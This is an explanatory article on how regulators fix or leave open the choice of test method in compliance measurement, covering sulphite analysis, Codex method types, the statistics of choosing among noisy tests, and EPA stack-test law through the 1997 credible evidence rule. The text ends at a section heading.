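# Prescribed reference methods and free choice of test method in compliance measurement

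## What a reference method is and what it fixes

Compliance measurement is testing that shows whether a product or activity meets a legal limit, such as a maximum amount of mercury in waste water, preservative in food or exhaust gas from a car. The company, laboratory or public body that has to meet the limit is the regulated party, and it often runs the tests itself or pays someone else to run them. There is usually more than one respectable way to measure the same thing, and the results do not always agree, so someone has to decide how much say the regulated party gets over its own test. Regulators of air, water, food, medicines and cars have answered this question differently. It now also applies to developers of AI models, who pick many of the tests by which the public judges those models.

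Sulphite labelling is a small example. Sulphites are preservatives that keep dried fruit from browning and drinks from spoiling, and a minority of people have allergic-type reactions to them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires food makers to declare them on the label when a food contains 10 parts per million or more (10 milligrams per kilogram, or mg/kg). FDA chemists long checked this with the optimised Monier-Williams method. The FDA's *New Method for the Analysis of Sulfites in Foods* (2022), a change to the labelling regulations, added liquid chromatography with tandem mass spectrometry (LC-MS/MS), a newer procedure, alongside it.

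*Comparison of three different methods for the determination of sulphur dioxide* (Bhujel, Asare and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study of cauliflower with no added sulphite, in which Monier-Williams titration gave 12.6 mg/kg and LC-MS/MS gave 3.9 mg/kg. The food would need a sulphite label under the first result but not under the second.

The gap comes from the chemistry of the two methods. In the Monier-Williams method the analyst boils the sample in acid, which turns any sulphite present into sulphur dioxide gas. A stream of nitrogen carries the gas into hydrogen peroxide, where it becomes sulphuric acid. The analyst then measures how much alkali is needed to neutralise that acid. But cabbages, onions and garlic contain other sulphur compounds, and chemists think the hot acid breaks some of these down into sulphur dioxide too. For LC-MS/MS the analyst soaks the sample in weak formaldehyde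 instead of boiling it in acid. The formaldehyde converts the sulphite into a stable compound, which the analyst identifies by its mass.

The newer method does not always give the true value. In *Determination of Sulfites in Food using Liquid Chromatography-Tandem Mass Spectrometry (LC-MS/MS)* (2023), FDA chemist Katie Carlos reports false readings of 25 to 98 parts per million for eight commercial garlic powders. The old method gives accurate results for most foods that contain sulphite, according to an FDA research poster.

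### The terms

A test method is the full written procedure for getting a reported result from a sample or product, including the sampling, the conditions and the calculation. An FDA document that states how many grams to weigh and how long to spin the tube for LC-MS/MS is a test method, while LC-MS/MS itself is a technique. A reference method is the test method that a law, a regulator or a standards body names as the official way to measure a quantity. An alternative method is any other method that a regulated party may use, usually after showing that it agrees with the reference method.

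Three terms describe most of the ways a method can go wrong. Bias is how far results run high or low on average. Precision is how closely repeated results agree. The detection limit is the smallest amount a method can reliably tell from zero. Bhujel and colleagues measured all three for a set of sulphite tests by dissolving a known amount of sulphite salt in water and checking how much each test detected.

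| Method | Found, of a known 100 mg/kg | Found, of a known 10 mg/kg | Spread of repeat results at 100 mg/kg | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour reaction read by a spectrophotometer | 89.5% | 85.3% | 2.8% | 1 mg/kg |
| Modified Monier-Williams titration | 82.0% | 84.7% | 3.9% | 2 mg/kg |
| Test strip read by a small meter | 75.2% | too little to detect | 13.2% | 10 mg/kg |

All three read low. If food behaved like water, titration would measure a product containing 11 mg/kg of sulphites at about 9.3, and its maker could leave sulphites off the label. But titration read too high on the cauliflower. A bias figure for a method therefore doesn't mean much without the kind of sample it applies to, and a regulated party that knows its own product will often know whether a method reads high or low on it.

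The detection limit also matters legally. US regulations treat sulphite as present once a food holds a "detectable amount", which they set at 10 parts per million. The FDA gives the same figure as the detection limit of its Monier-Williams method.

### What a test leaves open

Two laboratories can both claim to have "tested for sulphites" and still have made different decisions at every stage. Unless a rule closes them, these are the choices:

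- Sampling, meaning which sacks or bottles to open, and how many. At the 45th session of the methods committee of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations food-standards body, New Zealand objected to sampling plans for several Asian foods. Leprêtre, who wrote up the session in March 2026, describes the complaint: the plans guarded against the producer's risk (rejecting a good lot) more than the consumer's (accepting a bad one). The committee endorsed them anyway and passed the objections on.
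- Preparation. Carlos gives separate instructions for juices, canned fruit, dried vegetables and shredded coconut. For microplastics in table salt no such instructions have been agreed, and Korea told the Codex committee that laboratories differ so much in preparation, and in the particle sizes they look for, that their results are hard to compare.
- Instrument. Bhujel and colleagues found no sulphite in a packet of dried cranberries by titration or by spectrophotometer. The test strip gave 80 mg/kg, probably because colour and loose particles from the fruit got onto it.
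- Conditions, such as temperature, time and acid strength. The same team used stronger acid than usual in their titration in order to shorten the boiling.
- Number of runs. The FDA document calls for two, which must differ by less than 20%. Results of 9.2 and 10.8 would satisfy that requirement with the legal limit lying between them.
- Laboratory. A procedure may work for its inventor and fail elsewhere, which is why eleven laboratories took part in the trial of the FDA's LC-MS/MS method. A company that may send its samples anywhere has this choice too.
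- Calculation. LC-MS/MS yields a figure for sodium sulphite, which the analyst converts to sulphur dioxide with the ratio 126 to 64. A reading of 15 mg/kg becomes 7.6, and is now under the limit. Protein has a similar wrinkle, since laboratories measure nitrogen and multiply. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *CODEX STAN 234-1999*, its master list of methods, uses 6.25 for some foods and 5.7 for others, so that 2% nitrogen means either 12.5% protein or 11.4%.
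- Which result to report. It might be the average, the latest run, or whatever remains after the analyst throws out the odd ones. For large lots of spices, the Codex committee had to ask whether one sublot over the limit condemns the whole lot or only itself.

Any of these can be innocent, but they can also be used for method shopping, which means choosing a method, laboratory or test set-up because it will give a favourable result.

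A good reference method fixes most of the choices an analyst would otherwise make, down to small details. Carlos's basic procedure starts with 50 grams of sample, give or take half a gram, and 100 grams of solvent. The analyst blends them for about two minutes, takes 15 grams of the mixture, adds more solvent, turns the tube at 70 revolutions a minute for ten minutes, treats it with ultrasound for eight, spins it in a centrifuge for five, and then repeats the extraction. The procedure deliberately leaves other things open. Laboratories may substitute equivalent reagents and equipment, and the rules for combining samples from a shipment are in a separate document.

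A written method may also leave out how its results are interpreted. *FAQ Sulfites* (2026), from the American Spice Trade Association (ASTA), quotes a 2007 article on garlic, which gives results of 50 to 200 parts per million by Monier-Williams even with no sulphite added. According to the article, the FDA assumed that somebody had added sulphites to dried garlic only when the result passed 230. The association stresses that this was an informal guideline and never official policy. The working threshold for garlic was therefore 23 times the one in the regulation, and it was not in the test method.

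### Quantities that exist only through a method

A litre of water contains some amount of mercury whether or not anybody measures it. A chemist can therefore test a method by adding a known quantity of mercury to clean water and comparing the result with the amount added. If the method reads 8% low, it is wrong.

Other quantities, called method-defined quantities, have no value apart from the procedure that produces them. A car's fuel use on a set sequence of speeds is one, and the Howard mould count, used in food testing, is a purer case. *Howard Cell Counting Chambers*, from the microscope supplier ProSciTech, describes how an analyst examines 25 fields under a microscope and marks a field as positive if the combined length of up to three mould filaments exceeds one sixth of the field's diameter. The result is the percentage of positive fields. If the threshold were one third of the diameter,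 the same sample would score the same or lower, and neither score would be closer to the "real" mould count, because there isn't one. The FDA's *General Testing Method Recommendations for Mold Count* (2024) still advises private laboratories on how to use the method.

This is why free choice of method doesn't work for method-defined quantities. A company that wants to use its own method for mercury can show that it finds the right amount in samples of known content. But a company that changes the one-sixth rule in a mould count is measuring a different quantity, to which the legal limit doesn't apply, so letting companies choose the method would in effect let them choose the limit. A regulator might still accept a quicker substitute that reliably predicts the official result, but the substitute can only be checked against the official procedure.

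The Codex committee faced this problem in a draft standard for omega-3 oils made from microbes. Leprêtre reports that the draft had a single provision for moisture and volatile matter, while the available methods heat the oil to either 103 °C or 130 °C. The higher temperature should drive off more. The committee gave the drafters two options, which were to set a separate limit for each temperature or to choose one method.

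Some quantities don't fall neatly on one side. Sulphite is a substance, like mercury, but the procedure affects how much of it is measured. Carlos describes the FDA method as measuring free sulphite "plus a reproducible portion of bound sulfite", and that portion depends on the procedure. Bhujel and colleagues ran their accuracy tests in water because sulphite added to a food binds to it, often irreversibly. The FDA team did add sulphite to foods such as hummus and potato chips, and recovered between 80% and 115% of it. Those recoveries are decent, but they leave some doubt about the correct value for a given food.

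### The four Codex types

The Codex system makes this distinction in its rules. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Procedural Manual* (2014) sorts food-testing methods into four types, and the Commission's *Comprehensive guidance for the process of submission, consideration and endorsement of methods* adds rules on which types may coexist for the same food and requirement.

| Type | Role | Food example | What may stand beside it |
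|---|---|---|---|
| I, defining | The only way to establish the value, because the value exists only in terms of the method | Howard mould count | No Type II or Type III method |
| II, reference | The one method recommended for disputes and for calibrating others | Potentiometric method (which reads a voltage) for halides, the family of salts that includes table salt | Any number of Type III methods |
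| III, alternative approved | Meets the committee's requirements for inspection and regulatory use | Volhard or Mohr titration for chlorides | A Type II method, which must exist |
| IV, tentative | Traditional or new, without enough validation data yet | Protein in quinoa by the method ISO 1871 | Other types, if the committee finds it useful |

The committee chooses the reference method (Type II) from the acceptable candidate methods (Type III). It prefers candidates with better selectivity (the ability to respond only to the target substance), better precision, and validation on the food in question. Under the guidance, where several Type III methods exist, they should lead to equivalent decisions on whether a food complies. The two sulphite methods would not do so for cauliflower, though they might well for dried apricots.

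A Type I method normally excludes all others, so the committee is careful about assigning that type. Several Latin American countries believed that the quinoa method was robust enough to be Type I, and Peru recorded a reservation when the committee kept it at Type IV. According to Leprêtre, the committee did so because another method, ISO 20483, may soon cover quinoa, and a Type I label would make the present method harder to replace. In exceptional, justified cases, a Type IV method may stand beside a Type I method, according to the USDA (US Department of Agriculture) report on the committee's 43rd session.

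### Three positions on the freedom to choose

Regulators have three broad ways to deal with regulated parties that want to choose their own tests. They can prescribe a single method and accept no other, as Codex does with Type I methods. They can set performance criteria for sensitivity, bias and precision and accept any method that meets them, which Codex committees may do instead of naming a Type II or Type III method. Or they can let the parties use any method for routine testing and keep an official method for settling disputes. The sulphite rule is close to this third approach. The FDA lets manufacturers use any scientifically adequate method but tells them to do so "recognizing that FDA will rely on the methods established by this rulemaking". The rule establishes two methods, so the outcome of a dispute over cauliflower would depend on which one the agency ran. The FDA has said that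 LC-MS/MS will be its primary method.

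## The arithmetic of choosing among test methods

A company's gain from choosing its own test depends on how much the tests disagree and how many it may try. Suppose a rule limits a substance to 100 units and a company's product contains 104. The company can choose among several methods, none of which gives results that are too high or too low on average. Each method's random errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 4, so about two-thirds of its results fall within 4 units of the true value. The errors are also independent, so a low result from one method doesn't make a low result from another more likely.

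The product passes a single test only if the error is at least 4 units in the company's favour, which happens 16% of the time. If the company runs five methods and reports only the lowest result, the product fails only if all five results exceed the limit of 100. The chance of that is 0.841 to the fifth power, or 42%, so the product passes 58% of the time. If the regulator makes the company report the average of the five results instead, the product passes about 1% of the time.

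| Methods tried | Chance that the lowest result passes | Expected lowest result | Chance that the average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 104.0 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 101.7 | 8% |
| 5 | 58% | 99.3 | 1% |
| 10 | 82% | 97.8 | 0.08% |
| 20 | 97% | 96.5 | under 0.001% |

In general, let $L$ be the limit, $\mu$ the true value, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\Phi(z)$ the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations from its mean. One test passes with probability $p$, and the lowest of $k$ independent tests passes with probability $P_k$:

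$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{L-\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The expected lowest result is

$$\mu - \sigma e_k, \qquad e_k = k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve itself and $e_k$ is the expected highest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The first few extra tests therefore do most of the work. An AI developer that submits many versions of a model to a public leaderboard and keeps the best score benefits from the same formula, with the sign reversed.

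Choosing the best of several noisy results can get a product through if it is slightly over the limit, but it rarely hides a gross violation. A product at 101 passes on the best of five results 92% of the time, while a product at 112 passes on the best of ten only about 1% of the time.

### When the methods err together

It is optimistic to assume that the errors are independent. If all five laboratories receive material from the same unrepresentative sack, their results will share the same sampling error. Two methods that extract the substance in the same way will also tend to miss the same part of it.

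To allow for this, split each error into a part that all the methods share and a part that is the method's own, and let $\rho$ be the shared fraction of the variance. It is also the correlation between any two methods' errors. The expected lowest result becomes $\mu - \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_k$, because the company can only select on the part that differs. The pass probability has to be averaged over the shared part $z$:

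$$P_k = 1-\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(z)\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{(L-\mu)/\sigma-\sqrt{\rho}\,z}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)\right]^k dz$$

For five methods and the product at 104, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Chance that the lowest result passes | Expected lowest result | Chance that the average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 99.3 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 100.7 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 102.5 | 15% |
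| 1 | 16% | 104.0 | 16% |

Correlation between the methods' errors reduces the gain from picking the most favorable result, but it also makes averaging the results less effective. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging passes the noncompliant product 10% of the time, compared with 1% when the errors are uncorrelated, because it cannot remove an error that all the results share.

### Three routes to a favourable result

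In the example so far, a company repeats a noisy test until it gets a favorable result by chance. Averaging all the results solves this problem, provided the company can't leave any out.

A company can also pick a method that it knows reads low on its product, which does not require luck or hiding failed results. Suppose one method reads 5% low and so averages 98.8 on the product at 104. A single test then passes 62% of the time, the average of five tests 75%, and the average of twenty 91%. Replication normally protects the regulator against noise, but here it makes a wrong pass more likely.

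A company may not know the methods' biases in advance, but it can learn them from the first round of testing. If the differences among the five methods are lasting biases for that product rather than one-off noise, the 58% chance applies only to that first round. If one of the methods gives a favorable result, the company can use it on every later batch and appear consistent.

The last route is to choose a method too insensitive to detect the substance. If a method detects nothing below 150 units, the result for the product at 104 is always "not detected". Unlike noise, insensitivity can hide large violations, since a product at 140 would get the same result. The sulphite test strip has this weakness at the labelling threshold, and measuring mercury in waste water raised the same problem on a larger scale, as a later section describes.

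### Retesting and penalties

A regulator can let companies choose and then check some of the passes itself. Suppose a false pass is worth $G$ to the company, the regulator retests a fraction $q$ of passing products by the reference method, and a failed retest costs the company a penalty $F$. The product at 104 fails a single retest 84% of the time, so shopping pays when

$$G > 0.84\,qF$$

If the regulator retests 5% of products, the penalty has to be about 24 times the gain before the company loses by shopping.

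This assumes that the company knows its product is at 104, cares only about expected money, and keeps $G$ even if the product fails a retest. If it has to give $G$ back, the multiple falls slightly, to about 23. The calculation also assumes that the retest is a single run of an unbiased method with the same standard deviation of 4, and that its error is independent of the company's results. These assumptions about the retest are the easiest to break. If the regulator retests with the method that reads 5% low, the product fails only 38% of the time and the penalty has to be 52 times the gain. If it retests with the insensitive method, no penalty is large enough.

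The condition above determines whether a false pass is worth having, and the price of a test determines whether it is worth trying to get one. If a false pass is worth $100,000, the penalty is $500,000 and the chance of a retest is 5%, the expected penalty is about $21,000, which leaves a net gain of $79,000. Each new independent test has a 16% chance of producing a false pass, so it is worth up to about $12,500 to the company. Earlier failures don't change this calculation, so a company that finds the first test worth buying has no reason to stop until it passes, which takes a little over six tests on average. If the tests' errors are correlated, however, each failure suggests that the shared error is unfavourable, and the company does better to give up or look for a different kind of method.

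Very large penalties also hit honest companies. A product at 96 complies, but it fails a single retest 16% of the time. With the penalty at 24 times $G$ and a 5% chance of a retest, its maker faces an expected penalty of almost a fifth of $G$. Averaging five retests lowers the failure rate to about 1% and nearly removes that expected penalty.

### Shopping for a judge whom buyers believe

Economists have studied a related problem, in which the owner of a product chooses who will certify it. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses this choice for authors, issuers of securities and sponsors of technical standards. Unlike the arithmetic above, the model includes an audience that can refuse to believe the certificate.

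Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the model in a few lines. A proposed standard has a known strength $a$ and a hidden quality $b$, and its sponsor can offer users a concession $c$, such as cheaper patent licences. Users get $a+b+c$ and adopt the standard only if they expect that sum to be positive. The sponsor picks a certifier, which learns $b$ and endorses the standard when

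$$a+b+c+\alpha\,\pi(c) \ge 0$$

Here $\pi(c)$ is the sponsor's profit and $\alpha$ is the weight the certifier gives it. A certifier with a high $\alpha$ is friendly to sponsors.

In a simple example without concessions, the sponsor's profit is 1 and $b$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. If the standard is fairly weak, with $a=-0.5$, a certifier that ignores the sponsor's profit endorses it only when $b$ is at least 0.5, a quarter of the time. A certifier with $\alpha=0.5$ endorses it half the time, and users still adopt because they break even on average when they see the endorsement. A certifier with $\alpha=1$ endorses it three-quarters of the time, but users expect a loss and ignore the endorsement. The sponsor therefore chooses the certifier with $\alpha=0.5$. The sponsor of a stronger standard, with $a=-0.2$, could choose a certifier that gives its profit more weight and win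 endorsement 80% of the time.

So weak products seek tougher judges, and their sponsors make more concessions. Chiao and colleagues tested the prediction about concessions using data on nearly 60 standard-setting bodies. Bodies friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions, and the relationship was stronger in fields with many rival bodies. This is a correlation across organisations, though it fits the theory well.

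Lerner and Tirole, in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, the working paper behind the 2006 article, also found that regulating the choice of certifier can't improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation makes society worse off when the standard is attractive.

This conclusion does not carry over to compliance testing. In the model, shopping stays limited because users discount a friendly certifier's endorsement. Under a legal limit, a pass by any accepted method usually counts, and a product that barely passed the most lenient one may be sold on the same terms as a product that passed the strictest. Unless its customers look into the method themselves, the company then has no reason to pick a credible test, so the regulator has to discount passes from lenient methods.

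### When a regulator can correct for selection

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a decision-maker who sees random results with one who sees the best few from a larger hidden batch and knows the size of the batch. When errors are normally distributed, the selected results are more informative than the same number of random ones.

Suppose the regulator knows that every company runs five independent tests and reports the lowest. If it lowers the pass mark from 100 to 96.7, the product at 104 passes 16% of the time, as it would on one random test against 100. But a compliant product at 96 passes 98.5% of the time, compared with 84% on one random test. The regulator does better than with one random test because the lowest of five results varies less than a single result, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 instead of 4. It would do better still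 if it saw all five results.

Whether selection helps a decision-maker who sees the highest result depends on the shape of the error distribution. Di Tillio and colleagues found that selection also helps with logistic errors, which resemble normal ones but have fatter tails. It hurts when the errors are exponential, meaning that they run in one direction only and large ones are fairly common. With errors from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, selection neither helps nor hurts, because taking the best of $k$ raises every result by a fixed amount that the decision-maker can subtract exactly. For a company that reports its lowest result, the same findings hold with the error distributions reversed. Laboratory errors probably also include a few blunders, such as a spilled extract or a swapped vial, that none of these distributions describes, and reporting the lowest result tends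 to select them.

The bigger difficulty for the regulator is knowing how many tests the company ran. If the regulator sets the mark at 96.7 on the assumption of five tests, and an honest company runs one, its compliant product at 96 passes only 57% of the time. If a determined company runs twenty, its product at 104 passes half the time. Suppose instead that the regulator leaves the mark at 100, the two products are equally common, and both errors matter equally. Two tests then do no worse than one, because the extra false passes for the product at 104 exactly offset the false failures avoided for the one at 96. Beyond two, the result gets worse as the number of tests grows. With five tests, false passes are 42 percentage points higher than with one, and false failures are only 16 points lower.

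In the draft version of *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) considered a case where the decision-maker thinks one hidden draw and two are equally likely. This uncertainty always did some harm, but the selected result was still often better than a random one, except when the decision-maker leaned strongly towards acceptance beforehand. A regulator probably leans that way where most products comply. In the 2021 version, they warn that larger uncertainty tends to do harm and leave a full analysis as an open problem.

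The 2018 draft also describes a rat race. Once a regulator expects companies to select which results they report and adjusts for it, a company that runs only one test and reports it looks worse than it is, so it has to run extra tests too. With Gumbel errors, everyone pays for more tests but the decisions stay the same.

Regulators might respond by asking to see every result. If companies could prove that they had shown everything, those with good results would do so, and a regulator could suspect the rest. But Di Tillio and colleagues give conditions under which a decision-maker should ask for just one result and tolerate the hidden testing. Reading results must take the decision-maker some effort or expense, hidden tests must be very cheap for the other side, and the errors must be normally distributed or have similarly thin tails. The company then pays for the information, and the regulator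 allows for the selection when it reads the result. This works only if the regulator correctly predicts the number of hidden tests, which is hard when laboratories charge different prices and companies have different amounts at stake.

Disclosure rules can reveal how many attempts were made. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) contrasts credit-rating agencies with the companies that run the SAT and GMAT, the American admission tests for colleges and business schools. The testing companies disclosed a candidate's earlier attempts, while the agencies could leave a rating unpublished when the issuer disliked it, in return for what the US Securities and Exchange Commission called a "break-up fee". In June 2008 the Commission proposed that agencies publish all their ratings.

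In Farhi and colleagues' model, sellers often try a demanding certifier that keeps its rejections secret, then move down to an easier one. If half of all acceptable products are of high quality, and half of the sellers try the demanding certifier first, a buyer who sees the easier certificate should put the chance of high quality at one in three. The buyer can calculate this only by knowing what share of sellers try the demanding certifier first. The hidden rejections also lower the buyer's estimate of quality for sellers who went straight to the easier certifier.

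Shared errors and known biases are harder to deal with than an unknown number of tests. Di Tillio and colleagues show that when every draw contains the same extra error, the decision-maker can learn only the sum of that error and the true value, however many draws there are. A regulator can correct a bias if it knows how large the bias is for that product, and the FDA's informal threshold of 230 for dried garlic was a rough correction of this kind. The insensitive method gives no number to correct, because it reports both a product at 104 and a product at 20 as "not detected".

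## The case for one prescribed test method

A regulator that prescribes one test method doesn't have to guess which other methods a company tried first, or how low a reading the chosen one gives for its product. If every company has to run the same unbiased test once, the maker of the product at 104 can't raise its 16% chance of passing by looking for a method that gives lower readings. American law on emissions from factories and power stations worked roughly this way from the early 1970s until the 1990s. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits under the Clean Air Act, and its regulations named the test for showing whether a plant met them.

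### What a stack test fixes

A stack test measures what comes out of an industrial chimney, or stack. The reference method typically specifies what to measure (such as the mass or concentration of a chemical), over what period, and how to take and analyse the samples. The individual limit may add other conditions. In the early 1970s, for instance, EPA allowed new cement kilns to emit 0.30 pounds of dust per ton of raw material fed in. A plant had to meet that limit as an average over two hours while running at or above its maximum production rate. Without the production condition, it could have slowed down on the day of the test.

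Method 9 is the reference method for opacity, which is how much a plume of smoke blocks the light. A trained observer stands outside and judges the plume by eye, with the sun at a set angle to it, so the method needs no probe in the chimney.

In *Clean Air Implementation Project v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1998), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit counted about 130 reference tests, more than fifty of them in one appendix for newly built or modified plants. There are fewer tests than limits because one test can serve many limits.

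A plant could use a method other than the prescribed one if EPA agreed. EPA's *Credible Evidence Revisions* (1997) describes a long-standing provision under which a plant could show compliance by an approved equivalent or alternative method, and EPA could waive the test for a plant that had shown compliance satisfactorily in another way. States that write their own air plans could also adopt an alternative method after EPA had reviewed and approved it. Prescribing a method therefore meant that a plant couldn't switch on its own authority after seeing which procedure gave the more favorable result.

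### Why regulators prescribe

The simplest reason to prescribe one method is that it makes results comparable. If two plants report 0.25 and 0.35 pounds per ton by the same procedure, the second is probably dirtier. If they used different procedures, the difference may come from the chemistry of the tests, as it did with the cauliflower.

A single prescribed method also lets a plant know in advance what will count as a violation. By the 1990s, industry was making this argument most forcefully. Companies told EPA that a limit was incomplete without a reference method to define, consistently and reproducibly, the level of performance that counts as compliance. Some argued that enforcing a limit with unspecified evidence would deny them the fair warning that the US Constitution requires. EPA rejected the constitutional argument, reasoning that fair warning concerns the standard a company must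 meet, not the evidence that might prove a breach. But it agreed to keep the wording that compliance "shall" be determined by the official tests, which it had proposed in 1993 to soften to "may".

A prescribed method also stops companies from choosing whichever test method gives them the best result. They can still choose the laboratory and the day of the test. Two later sections cover how much those choices matter, using California's single cannabis method and the test cycles for cars as examples.

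The least obvious reason to prescribe one method is that the strictness of a limit depends on how compliance is measured. Regulators usually set a limit after using a particular method to measure what good plants achieve. If enforcement later relies on a method that gives higher readings, the limit becomes harder to meet even though the number hasn't changed.

### Portland Cement and the matching principle

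Soon after the Clean Air Act took its modern form, cement manufacturers challenged EPA's limits for new cement plants in *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The D.C. Circuit sent the limits back to the agency, partly because EPA had given manufacturers its test results and methods too late for them to comment.

According to the opinion, reproduced on Justia, EPA had tested a kiln at the Dragon Cement plant, reportedly one of the twelve best-controlled in the country, and found 0.20 pounds of dust per ton, below the limit of 0.30. But the longest sampling run there lasted 30 minutes, while plants would have to comply on two-hour averages. In a handwritten note, EPA's contractor also recorded that the dust filter was too small and that the plant was holding back production because of it. Compliance tests, though, had to run at full production. So EPA might have shown only that a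 kiln could meet the limit under easier conditions than it was going to impose.

The court said that a significant difference between the techniques used to set a limit and those used to enforce it "raises serious questions about the validity of the standard", and that EPA had to explain the discrepancy. It added that an agency could also fix such a mismatch by rewriting the sampling rules instead of the limit.

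The manufacturers' own evidence shows why a reading and the limit it is compared with should be based on the same test method. Three tests at a second plant, in Oregon, had given 0.535, 0.361 and 0.291 pounds per ton, and the manufacturers pointed out that only the last met the limit. The court thought they had overlooked that EPA's final rule dropped one of the proposed sampling techniques, which weakened any comparison between those readings and the final limit.

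The other half of the case concerned EPA's 10% opacity limit for cement kilns. The manufacturers cited a government trial in which six trained inspectors all rated a white plume with a known opacity of 0% above 0%, and three rated it above 20%. When the true figure was 20%, five of the six rated it too high, two of them at almost 40%. The court didn't find this decisive, since the manufacturers' complaint was about low opacities in particular, but it told EPA to show that observers could measure 10% with reasonable accuracy. It also distinguished using a method to observe possible violations from making that method the standard itself. Eleven years later a different court considered that distinction in another case about visual smoke readings.

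### How an exclusive method can protect a violator

If only the reference test can prove a violation, regulators cannot prove one that occurs when nobody is running the test. EPA took its figures on testing from a 1990 report by the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress. Inspectors visited major plants about once a year, and reference tests typically took place once every five years. Such a test can take a week or more and cost up to $100,000. A test lasting a full week would cover about 0.4% of the five years.

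The 0.4% wasn't a random sample either, because plants usually scheduled, set up and ran the tests themselves and could tune their equipment beforehand. Pennsylvania officials estimated that on-site inspections might be 50 times less likely to detect a violation than continuous monitoring, in which an instrument in the stack takes constant readings. Many plants already had such instruments.

In *United States v. Kaiser Steel* (1984), EPA accused a California steelmaker of breaking opacity limits and offered expert testimony about days without a Method 9 reading. A federal district court read EPA's regulations as making Method 9 the only admissible evidence, so it rejected the testimony and held that EPA could prove violations only for days with a Method 9 reading.

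Under the Kaiser Steel reading, Method 9 excluded continuous opacity monitoring, which is more accurate. This is odd because EPA uses continuous opacity monitors to certify Method 9's human observers. The monitors shine a calibrated light through the smoke and work at night.

Congress responded in 1990 by telling courts setting a penalty to consider how long a violation had lasted "as established by any credible evidence", including evidence other than the official test. A Senate report on the bill said the change overruled Kaiser Steel to the extent that the court had excluded such evidence. The statute is narrower than the report, because it mentions credible evidence only in connection with the length of a violation. Senator Chafee had also described the clause as applying once EPA had established a violation by a formal test. EPA followed the report's broader reading, and also relied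 on an older clause that lets it bring cases on the basis of "any information available".

### The credible evidence rule

In October 1993, EPA proposed removing the language behind the Kaiser Steel decision as part of a larger plan to make plants monitor themselves more closely. It suspended the monitoring plan in 1995 and went ahead with only the change to the evidence rules. That change alarmed smaller companies. In *The "Any Credible Evidence" Rule is Incredible!*, a column for the metal-finishing trade, Altmayer (1996) warned that groups would threaten weak lawsuits to win settlements, and asked EPA to define which evidence would count.

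In its final rule of February 1997, EPA deleted the lists of presumptively credible evidence that were in its 1993 draft and left judges to decide what evidence is credible. Under the rule, nothing in the regulations prevents the use, "including the exclusive use", of credible evidence relevant to whether a plant would have complied if someone had performed the appropriate test. Government, citizens and plants can all rely on such evidence.

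The condition at the end of that sentence keeps the reference method as the standard, because other evidence counts only for what it implies about the result of the official test. Filter temperature records can be used if the temperatures track the emissions measured during a stack test. An expert may testify that a plant with its controls switched off would have failed the test. But the party offering the evidence doesn't have to recreate every test condition. In EPA's example, a party relying on an opacity monitor need not prove that the sun was shining.

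### Does more evidence make a limit stricter?

Trade associations for carmakers, steel producers, oil companies and others went to court. Their main argument, which came from Portland Cement, was that the test was part of the limit, so changing how EPA proved a violation changed the limit, and EPA had not followed the required procedure for each limit. They argued that a more sensitive method might find emissions above the limit when the original test would have found them below it. They also argued that even an equally good method, if run continuously, would catch fluctuations that occasional tests had missed.

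EPA answered the first objection by pointing to the link to the reference test. On the second, it noted that the Clean Air Act defines an emission limit as one that applies "on a continuous basis", apart from specific exemptions such as start-up and shutdown. The agency said that more radar guns catch more speeding drivers without changing the speed limit.

The analogy is legally sound, but industry's objection about testing frequency had some merit. Some companies claimed that the limits had been designed for plants that would meet them 95% of the time and be tested once a year. Such a plant would fail about once in twenty years with annual tests, but about 18 times a year with daily tests.

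Suppose the limit is 100 and a plant's daily emissions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4. To keep the chance of a failed test at 5% a year, a plant tested once a year needs average emissions of 93.4, while one tested every day needs an average of 85.5 if the days are independent. Real emissions are similar on neighbouring days, which would shrink the gap, but plants tested more often still need a bigger safety margin when any single exceedance counts as a violation.

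Whether that is unfair depends on how EPA set the limit. If EPA had chosen a limit that well-run plants would exceed one day in twenty, and had relied on infrequent testing to miss most of those days, using continuous evidence would have made the limit stricter. EPA denied this and said that where emissions varied, it had adjusted the limit, lengthened the averaging period or written in an allowance. It had asked industry to identify limits that a well-run plant couldn't meet, and reported receiving a statistical re-analysis and a one-page graph about one industrial boiler.

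EPA also cited a 1993 study by its Midwestern regional office, which found that about 95% of the plants with continuous sulphur dioxide monitors met their limits about 97% of the time or more. The remaining 3% included start-ups and other excused periods. This is decent evidence that most limits were achievable, but some plants had exceedances on record that an annual test would nearly always have missed. EPA gave an assurance that it wouldn't pursue trivial exceedances, but this did not bind citizens, who could also sue.

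Industry had another reason to feel misled. In the 1970s EPA had told some plants that it would not use readings from their monitors as the sole basis for enforcement without further rulemaking. In 1997 EPA said its new rule met that condition. Two months later its enforcement chief, Herman (1997), withdrew the old assurances in *Interim Policy and Guidance on the Use of "Credible Evidence"* and told staff that they could also use such evidence for violations that predated the rule.

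### What the courts decided

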